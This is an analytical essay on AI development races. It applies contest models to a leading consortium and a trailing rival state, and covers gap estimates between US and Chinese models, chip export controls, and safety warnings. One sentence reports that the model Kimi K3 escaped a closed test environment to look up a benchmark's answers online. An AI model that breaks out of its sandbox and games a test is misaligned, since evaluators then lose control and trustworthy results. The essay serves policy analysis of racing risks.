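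In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players bid for a prize in two stages and could learn something about each other's first bid. The theory predicts that a large head start discourages the laggard and also lets the leader relax. If the prize is worth 1 and the head start is 0.2, the formulas give average second-stage bids of 0.32 for the leader and 0.48 for the laggard. With a head start of 0.8, the bids fall to 0.02 and 0.18. In the experiment, larger head starts went with lower bids, but apparently only once the head start was fairly large.

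Past spending also influenced players' second bids in that experiment, although they could not recover the money. The effect was stronger among laggards than leaders. People who have already spent a lot on a race may therefore be slower to leave it than the theory predicts.

### Risk in other contests

Risk-taking is easier to measure in weightlifting, because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier attempt earns more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared the same athletes at different ranks within a competition, which removes much of the effect of differences in ability between lifters.

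Athletes took more risk as they fell from first to sixth place. In estimates that allow for the effect of earlier results on rank, an athlete in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than when in first. That is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next, though little more than 1 per cent of the weight on the bar. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and in the same estimates it disappeared between eleventh and fifteenth place. In simpler estimates it persisted further down the ranking, but the risk taken by athletes below seventeenth place could not be distinguished from the leader's.

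This matches the calculation above, where a gamble is most valuable to a competitor who is behind but within reach of the leader. The prizes are also steep near the top, since only the first three win medals and the gold medallist gets most of the fame. Athletes far down the ranking took only about as much risk as a leader, but they did not give up in the sense used in patent-race theory.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were at least 10 per cent more likely to lift a given weight when they were in sixth place than when they were in first. They suspect that leaders perform badly under pressure. If the same were true of AI developers, a leader could make mistakes even after deciding to be careful.

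Whether a gamble helps a laggard also depends on what the leader does. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) let two players choose between a safe and a risky strategy, and varied the correlation between the outcomes of the risky strategies. Both their theory and their experiment indicate that risk-taking depends on this correlation and on the size of the lead. Correlation matters because a leader who takes the same gamble stays ahead if both gambles always succeed or fail together, but if the gambles are independent, the laggard can overtake when its own succeeds and the leader's fails.

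*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams with clear incentives and found no support for the theoretical prediction that those behind take more risk. The extra risk-taking among weightlifters therefore does not extend to all competitions.

### What carries over to states and AI developers

In a race between a consortium and one outsider, D is second however far behind it is, so the evidence about sixth and seventeenth place can't be converted into months behind. D's choice depends on whether it believes that one success could put it in front. In AI, a new training method might do that, so D could have a reason to keep trying even if its ordinary progress was too slow to catch up.

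D's response also depends on the prize it expects. A company can make good profits from the second-best model, so its contest is not very decisive and steady work makes sense. A defence ministry that expects the winner to dominate every other country faces a much more decisive contest, even if the gap is the same. Some developers in D's country may therefore carry on as before while the government becomes more willing to gamble. Talk of a permanent victory could encourage the government to gamble by making second place look worthless.

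Giving up is also a different decision for a state than for a laboratory player or a weightlifter. Weightlifters spend nothing extra on their remaining attempts, so they have little reason to withdraw. A state must keep paying for chips and staff, which gives it a reason to quit, but a government that has spent billions may not want to admit that it wasted them. If governments also tend to continue because of what they have already spent, D might stay in the race well after its chances have become poor.

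The largest gap in the evidence is that it doesn't involve a shared disaster. A lifter who fails a lift loses one attempt, and a setback in the race game costs a player a few pounds. D would have to weigh its chance of winning against a catastrophe for its own people, which is why D gambles in the models of hostile laggards only when enmity is high. These stakes might make a government more careful than a player in an experiment. But if D already thinks the consortium's system may ruin everyone, its own caution protects it less.

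If governments tend to copy an unsafe rival, as people do, the consortium's conduct may matter as much as the length of its lead. If it skipped precautions to get further ahead, it could prompt D to do the same. Taking precautions would set a better example, but only if D could see them, as the players in the experiment could see every move.

Denying technology to D could also make gambling look like its best option. A shortage of chips slows steady work, but it may do less to stop D from deploying a risky system early or trying an untested shortcut. If either gamble could still put D in front, it would be as attractive as before, while steady work would be less so.

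## Whether the racers know how large the gap is

The consortium and D can respond only to the gap they believe exists. That belief may be quite inaccurate once exclusion has ended joint research and visits between their laboratories.

In the basic model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the rival's enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a consortium with a lead of 0.3 (nine months in our example) chooses a level of 0.6. If it mistakenly believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses 0.2. This doubles the risk of disaster from 40 to 80 per cent, and the consortium then wins by a much wider margin than it needed.

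The consortium can also lose the race by overestimating its lead. Suppose the true lead is 0.1, but the consortium believes it is 0.3 and again chooses a safety level of 0.6. If D knows the truth, it can win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning is then worth nearly 0.5 to D, and staying behind only 0.3, so D overtakes. The consortium expected to win with a 40 per cent risk of disaster, but it loses and the risk rises to about 50 per cent.

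Both sides still do better than if the consortium had known the truth, because it would then have cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead. The consortium gets 0.25 from losing to a fairly careful D, but only 0.2 from winning with so little safety. This result holds only if enmity is moderate and the consortium never notices its error. If it discovers near the end that D is close behind, it must either accept defeat or drop most of its precautions when its systems are most dangerous.

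### Adding luck to the race

Both calculations assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* keeps most of the basic model, with two states, but adds luck. Each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, as before. A state whose performance is *d* ahead of its rival's wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

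where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. As *m* grows, the race approaches the basic model, where the better performer always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when they are developing a new version of an existing technology. By this reasoning, a race to train larger versions of familiar AI systems would be fairly decisive, and one that depended on an undiscovered method less so.

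Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. From then on it spent far more on speed, and less on safety relative to performance.

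Luck makes evenly matched rivals more cautious, because cutting precautions then improves their chance of winning only slightly. In the basic model, two equally capable teams that know they are equal take no precautions. When luck is added, we calculate that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity (*e*) is 0.9, that level is 0.22 when *m* is 10 and 0.74 when *m* is 3.

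It also makes misjudging the gap less dangerous. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and both sides believe the lead is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. In the basic model, this mistake adds 40 percentage points to the risk of disaster. We calculate that it adds about 15 points when *m* is 10, and 8 when *m* is 5.

### When learning the gap makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the same three conditions as the basic model: states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both. In their main example, enmity is 0.9 and μ, the largest possible gap in capability, is 1.44. We calculated the risks of disaster below from their formulas.

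| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk if states know neither capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0% | 28% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 73% | 11% | 47% | 52% |
| No luck | 100% | 20% | 49% | 49% |

Public information is less risky than private information until *m* reaches about 6, the value at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65 per cent chance of winning. In more decisive races, public information is riskier.

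The ranking changes because learning the gap leads distant rivals to take less risk and close rivals to take more. When *m* is 5, we calculate that informed states run a 56 per cent risk if they are level, 41 per cent if the gap is 0.5, and 15 per cent if it is 0.9. The average risk is about the same as with private information. When *m* is 10, the risk for level states rises to 78 per cent, and the reduction in risk between distant rivals no longer offsets the increase between close ones.

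A state with private information responds less to a change in decisiveness. It never learns that its rival is equally capable, so it has no reason to make the most extreme cuts to safety. But a weak state also never learns that it has almost no chance, so it keeps taking risks even in a race that depends largely on luck.

This explains most of the disagreement with the 2013 finding that information raises risk, since Armstrong and colleagues studied only the case without luck. The two kinds of information are equally risky in the table's last row only because of the value of μ. With a larger μ, public information would be riskier there too. Part of the 2013 finding holds at every level of decisiveness, because states that do not know even their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own.

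The choice between openness and secrecy matters less than one might expect from the debate about it. At an enmity of 0.9, it changes the risk by ten percentage points in the least decisive race in the table and by five or fewer in the others. In a decisive race between hostile states, the risk is about a half under both openness and secrecy.

The figures are also based on the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions if the loser's safety matters too, because each state's precautions then partly benefit its rival. If both states' precautions count equally, the 20 per cent risk in the last row becomes 56 per cent by our calculation, so not knowing the size of the gap protects much less.

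### The German atomic bomb

During the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, the United States feared that it was behind Germany when it was actually ahead. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split the uranium atom, in 1938, and some of the world's leading physicists still worked there. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead. But according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme.

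American secrecy helped the mistake persist. The project told military intelligence nothing about atomic energy, so intelligence officers did not know enough to assess German progress. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, finds it surprising that the United States and Britain appear to have spied so little on the programme they feared, especially given how hard they worked to sabotage its supply of heavy water.

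The Manhattan Project did not set up its own intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, until late 1943. By November 1944 the unit's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project late that year, when it was clear that Germany was not close. *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons. The others carried on, and the intended target had gradually shifted from Germany to Japan.

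The German physicists also misjudged the gap. In the summer of 1945, the Allies held ten of them in an English country house and secretly recorded their conversations. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reports that the physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima. Both sides had therefore thought Germany was ahead. A state that believes it has a comfortable lead has less reason to hurry, though the Germans had also slowed down because they doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war.

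This case shows that two capable governments can be wrong for years about who is ahead, and that a correction may come too late. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support the research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The case is weaker evidence that the mistake made the Americans less careful, since the war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry. The lesson for a consortium is to find out early what D has, and to let people who understand the consortium's own technology help interpret the evidence.

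A rival may also deliberately mislead others about the gap. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to persuade the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The Americans instead built missiles faster, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as an example of a laggard that takes risks because it does not know the gap. The Americans were ahead, so the case is perhaps a better example of a leader that underestimates its lead.

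### What a safety warning tells a competitor

A developer can reveal its progress without meaning to. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and began helping defenders repair the software. Anthropic warned people about a danger by announcing this, but it also let competitors know that it had a model capable of finding such flaws.

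Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this problem with two laboratories. One finds proof of a danger and can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders reduce the chance of an accident that would harm both laboratories. The first laboratory does not disclose in the warning how advanced its research is. The rival then decides whether to keep to its planned pace or speed up.

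The warning gives the rival reasons both to slow down and to hurry. Proof of the danger makes rushing look riskier. But advanced laboratories are more likely to find dangers, so the warning is also evidence that the first laboratory has made progress. If the rival still has a chance of catching up, that progress gives it more to gain from hurrying.

In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains by speeding up if it thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the first laboratory is advanced. Of the laboratories that find a danger, 70 per cent are advanced, so if all of them had to publish, the rival would speed up after every warning.

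When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose three times as much as the others if the rival speeds up. At one level of reward for reporting, 18 per cent of the advanced laboratories publish their findings, compared with 28 per cent of the rest. This lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories to exactly 60 per cent, at which the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up. It speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. If it did so every time, even fewer advanced laboratories would publish, and speeding up would no longer be worthwhile.

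Each warning on its own lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, and each decision to speed up raises it by four. We calculate that, counting the times the rival speeds up in response, a warning lowers the chance by about 0.6 points on average. A larger reward for reporting would produce more warnings, but the rival would also speed up more often. If it did so after more than three-quarters of warnings, the warnings would raise the chance of an accident on average.

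In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gains nothing else from giving them. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected the rival's response to cancel the reduction in risk. The result is less reassuring for real companies, which may also publish warnings to impress customers or regulators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

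Suppose laboratories can also report dangers confidentially to defenders, and that a confidential report lowers the chance of an accident by two points, rather than the three of a public warning, because it reaches fewer people. A laboratory that reports confidentially gives up a benefit of 0.25 but avoids the risk that the rival speeds up in response, which would mean a loss of 3 for an advanced laboratory. If the rival sped up after more than one public warning in 12, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to respond to the public warnings that remained. It therefore speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, compared with 61 per cent without the confidential channel. Laboratories of both kinds also report more dangers, and the overall reduction in the chance of an accident is more than six times as large.

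Ding chose these numbers as an illustration, and public records do not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that laboratories respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### What a consortium should reveal to D

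A consortium can't simply reveal its lead when it is long and hide it when it is short, because D would learn to treat silence as a sign that the race is close. Secrecy can itself reveal information. Ord recounts that in 1940 Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war they compared two editions of an official American report, noticed that a sentence about a problem with reactors had been removed, and inferred that the problem was important.

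The consortium therefore needs a policy it can stick to no matter how large its lead turns out to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues take what each state knows as given, so they compare such policies but do not explain how a state would choose one.

If success still depends heavily on luck or on undiscovered methods, the consortium should regularly publish what its systems can do. D may learn that it is far behind and compete less, and if it learns that it is close, it has only a moderate reason to cut corners. The consortium should let outsiders test the systems, since Khrushchev's experience suggests that boasting without proof is not enough. It can publish the results but withhold the methods, because those would help D catch up.

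If the race now consists of scaling up known methods, and a small advantage would probably decide it, the model implies that the consortium should keep its exact capabilities secret. But D will presumably do the same, which will make it harder for the consortium to avoid the Americans' mistake about Germany. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. If the consortium has a realistic chance of an agreement with D, it should therefore be more open than the model implies, and should ask D to reveal as much in return.

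In the model of Stafford and colleagues, proof that it is losing may persuade a hostile D that is only somewhat behind to deploy a weak system early. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility, though a laggard can still take fewer precautions. Before revealing a small lead, the consortium should ask whether D could still win the race with one risky attempt. If so, it should also offer D something when it reveals the lead, such as a share of the technology in return for restraint.

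The rule should be different for warnings about dangers, because saying nothing leaves people unprotected. If D could still catch up, the consortium should normally warn defenders in confidence, and warn the public when protecting people requires reaching a much wider audience. If D has no chance of catching up, a public warning is less likely to provoke it, and in Ding's model, news of the consortium's progress would discourage D from investing.

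D may also need the warning, since its systems could develop the same fault and cause a disaster that harms everyone. The consortium could give D a test for the fault, which D could run on its own systems. D might guess why the consortium had developed the test, but it would learn less than if it were told that the consortium's newest model had failed it.

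## Whether denied technology leaves a rival far behind and less careful

Most of the advice so far depends on whether D could still catch up, and on how careful and hostile it is. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so China's record offers some evidence on all three. But Chinese and American developers also differ in funding, legal requirements and customers, and nobody knows what Chinese laboratories would have built with all the chips they wanted.

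### How many months behind

Analysts often measure the gap by finding when a leading model first reached a trailing model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December 2026 the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score on an index of many tests 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so China looks closer just after a release than just before one.

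Most other estimates are longer. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months.

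In *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. It finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, counting an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Under a stricter test, the lag is six months.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post drawing on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. But private tests don't always show a wide gap. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model came second among all models on a fully private test of office work.

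The gap also varies widely between skills, which an average does not show. On a test of coding agents, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that the gap was far wider on difficult academic questions (39.4 against 65.8) and on rebuilding whole programs (31.5 against 65.0).

Percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent. Neither figure can be converted into months. The two publishers of the more striking official numbers are also not neutral. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, and NIST says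 CAISI's duties include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

Together, the estimates suggest that the best public Chinese models are three to nine months behind. The true gap could be longer, because Raschka's method leaves out unreleased models, but it still looks shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

### How much of the gap comes from denial

None of these estimates separates the effect of chip controls from the effects of other factors. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, when the controls were already in force, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

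Chinese developers have less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But these figures don't show whether the two companies spent less because nobody would sell them more chips or because they couldn't afford more.

A developer can also fall behind without any controls, so a six-month lag doesn't by itself prove that chip denial is working. Amazon, which can buy American chips freely, released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, nearly three times Kimi's lag. The comparison is loose, because Amazon may have cared more about cost than about matching the best models.

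We also don't know how fully the controls keep banned chips from Chinese laboratories. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is right, Kimi's scores show what a Chinese laboratory can do with access to those chips, and a stricter policy might leave such laboratories further behind.

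American companies also try to prevent distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. After they strengthened their defences in 2026, Chinese developers went more than two months without a major release, which many people took as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. The commentator 佘 (2026) replies in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro then improved despite the defences, and Moonshot attributes the earlier Kimi K3's gains to its own designs. This reply is only partly convincing, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, so anything K3 had learned from American models would have carried over.

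Denial probably widens the gap, since computing power is useful and Chinese laboratories have less of it. Any estimate in months would be a guess.

### Whether China looks likely to gamble or give up

In a decisive contest, a laggard keeps trying if one success could put it in front. Recent releases suggest that a Chinese developer could at least come close. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that the previous gap between the best open and closed models had been 12 points. By early December, after further American releases, Kimi was again 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

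One release therefore closed most of the gap, and the leaders reopened it within six weeks. Chinese developers have little reason to conclude that they have lost, and they have not stopped competing. We can be fairly confident that they are not far enough behind to give up.

It is much less certain whether they are close enough to gamble. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a hostile laggard gambles when it is somewhat behind but not when it is level, and a three-month lag could count as either. A government also cannot tell from coding test scores whether deploying its best system would give it a decisive advantage.

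### What dearer chips do to spending on safety

A chip shortage could make D less careful even if D never gambled, because safety research needs chips too. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how the price of computing power affects what competing developers spend on safety. The model suits export controls fairly well, because a developer that can't buy the best chips openly may still smuggle them, rent them abroad or use more chips of lower quality, all of which make computing power more expensive.

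Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Two formulas describe what the computing power buys:

performance = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^β

odds of safety = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The odds of safety are the chance that a system causes no disaster divided by the chance that it does, so odds of 19 to 1 mean a 5 per cent risk. *A* and *B* measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how quickly its results grow. θ, the important quantity, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Doubling performance halves the odds of safety if θ is 1 and cuts them to a quarter if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues call this added difficulty a safety tax.

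When identical developers pay the same price, a price rise makes them safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both one half, for example, quadrupling computing power doubles the result. Suppose more expensive chips lead a developer to cut its spending on both safety and performance to a quarter. The cut in safety spending halves its odds of safety. Its performance also halves, which multiplies those odds by 2 if θ is 1, leaving them unchanged overall, and by 4 if θ is 2, doubling them overall. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 29 per cent.

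Export controls raise the price of computing power for only one side. We solved the model for a consortium and D, starting from equal prices and a 5 per cent risk of disaster from each system, and then made D's computing power four times as expensive. We assumed that a disaster is as bad as victory is good.

| θ | Risk from the consortium's system | Risk from D's system | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
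| Any, at equal prices | 5.0% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.5, D pays four times as much | 4.7% | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| 1, D pays four times as much | 4.6% | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| 2, D pays four times as much | 4.5% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

The consortium becomes slightly more careful in every case because D is less of a threat. D becomes less safe if the safety tax is light, because its safety then depends mainly on what it spends on precautions, and it can now spend less. If the tax is heavy, D becomes safer, because it builds a weaker system that is easier to keep safe, and this more than makes up for the lower spending.

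Jensen and colleagues think a substantial safety tax is more likely, which favours denial. But they also cite evidence that language models become more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grow, so the question is open. The changes in the table are also small for a fourfold rise in price. D's enmity stays at 0.5 throughout, so the table leaves out any hostility that the controls create.

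Jensen and colleagues find, however, that total risk falls towards zero if one developer's computing power becomes cheap enough to give it a very large advantage. The others can no longer compete, so the favoured developer has no reason to rush and can invest heavily in safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk, so the researchers warn against judging moderate policies by extreme cases. The result assumes that the developer cares only about winning. If it wants powerful AI sooner for its own sake, it won't put all of its advantage into safety.

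They also found that if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to help its rival. But if one developer is only somewhat more careful, helping it often makes things worse, because the other cuts corners to keep up. Anthropic's argument that Chinese laboratories are less careful therefore supports denying them chips only if the difference is large.

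These findings come from solving the model for many sets of values, not from mathematical proofs. Developers also can't drop out in the model, so it doesn't cover the case where chips become so scarce that D gives up.

### The safety record of leading and trailing developers

Anthropic's figures, given earlier, suggest that Chinese developers publish fewer safety tests than American ones and that their models comply more readily with malicious requests. Constantin also reports that in August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

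Trailing developers may nevertheless have less dangerous systems to begin with. In July 2026 British and American government testers jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. A hacker would have gained more from the American models, though their developers can restrict who uses them.

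Moonshot can't do the same once it has published its weights, and this may explain much of the difference between the two countries. A developer that releases its weights cannot monitor users, update safeguards on copies or recall the model. Luong (2026) finds in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, which helps their models spread and improve. The leading American companies mostly sell access instead.

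Open release could result from trailing, since a developer that can't sell the best model may win users by giving a good one away. Amazon's decision to release Ergo's weights fits that explanation, and Amazon had not been cut off from chips. Chinese laboratories may also release their models because their government encourages it or because their customers won't pay much. Comparing the United States with China therefore can't isolate the effect of exclusion. A researcher would need developers that were equally far behind, released their models in the same way and were subject to the same laws, with only some of them cut off from chips.

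### Moonshot makes a model worse at hacking

Denial does not always make laggards careless. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training rather than release the most capable model it could. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the cuts. The company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

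Moonshot's choice to release a version of Kimi that was weaker at hacking had some effect on what attackers could download. In Moonshot's tests, the open model from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so the uncut Kimi would have been clearly better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, while the released version was slightly worse. Moonshot made this choice while it trailed, lacked chips and faced accusations from Washington.

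But the new model was still far more dangerous than the old one, which had scored 33.3 per cent. Moonshot's filtering removed about a sixth of the increase. The model kept the general coding skills that customers pay for, so the precaution probably lost Moonshot few sales and hardly slowed it down. Filtering data also takes little computing power, unlike the safety work in Jensen and colleagues' model. A laggard short of chips could therefore invest heavily in precautions that need little computing power while skimping on those that need a lot.

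Moonshot's stated rule resembles the reasoning of Fudenberg and Koh, who find that a follower adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. The rule is easy for a company that is behind to keep, and it would only really constrain Moonshot if the company took the lead. The comparison is imperfect because an open model below the frontier can give anyone an ability that others had restricted.

Regulation may also have influenced Moonshot's decision. About a week before the release, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have started filtering its data before then, but it may have known the proposal was coming. It may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers and governments. The case refutes the claim that a trailing, excluded developer always takes fewer precautions. It doesn't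 show how such a developer would behave if caution threatened its place in the race, and the filtering addressed misuse by customers, not loss of control over AI.

### Whether denial has made China more hostile

Some Chinese writers resent American restrictions and see American policy as an attempt to keep their country down, as 佘 and the *Global Times* article quoted earlier show. 佘 describes accusations of distillation as darts that American companies throw from the moral high ground, and treats Kimi K3.1 Pro's release as a national recovery. But commentators write for an audience, and a government might be calmer or more alarmed than its newspapers.

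There is at least as much evidence of urgency on the leading side. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that Chinese advances have increased pressure on American companies and left American policymakers with an important choice. Models of close races predict this pressure. If denying China technology fails to keep the gap wide, it may leave both countries in a hurry.

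Even the draft Chinese export controls are ambiguous. They cite the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems, which suggests that officials fear the technology. But a government that expected a contest with the United States might also want to keep its best hacking tools at home.

The two governments kept talking during all this. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. A month earlier, the United States had been preparing to make other countries choose between its coalition and China's. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but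 gave no details, while China said that AI should remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

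The talks count against the idea that denial makes all cooperation impossible. They also count a little against Anthropic's view that talks are most promising once the United States has a commanding lead, since they took place when the public gap was probably under a year. But supporters of the controls could answer that China agreed to talk because of the controls, and critics that it would have offered more without them. The sequence of events doesn't settle that argument. Neither side has yet agreed to slow down, admit inspectors or share technology, so the talks have not required either to give up any advantage.

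Resentment and enmity, in the models' sense, may also have moved in opposite directions, because enmity falls as the fear of disaster grows. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments were both voicing concern about AI's risks while China closed the gap. If Beijing's fear of losing control of AI has grown faster than its fear of an American victory, it has become less likely to gamble on safety, whatever its newspapers write about chips. A commitment that required a sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a Chinese data centre, would be stronger evidence of this than public statements.
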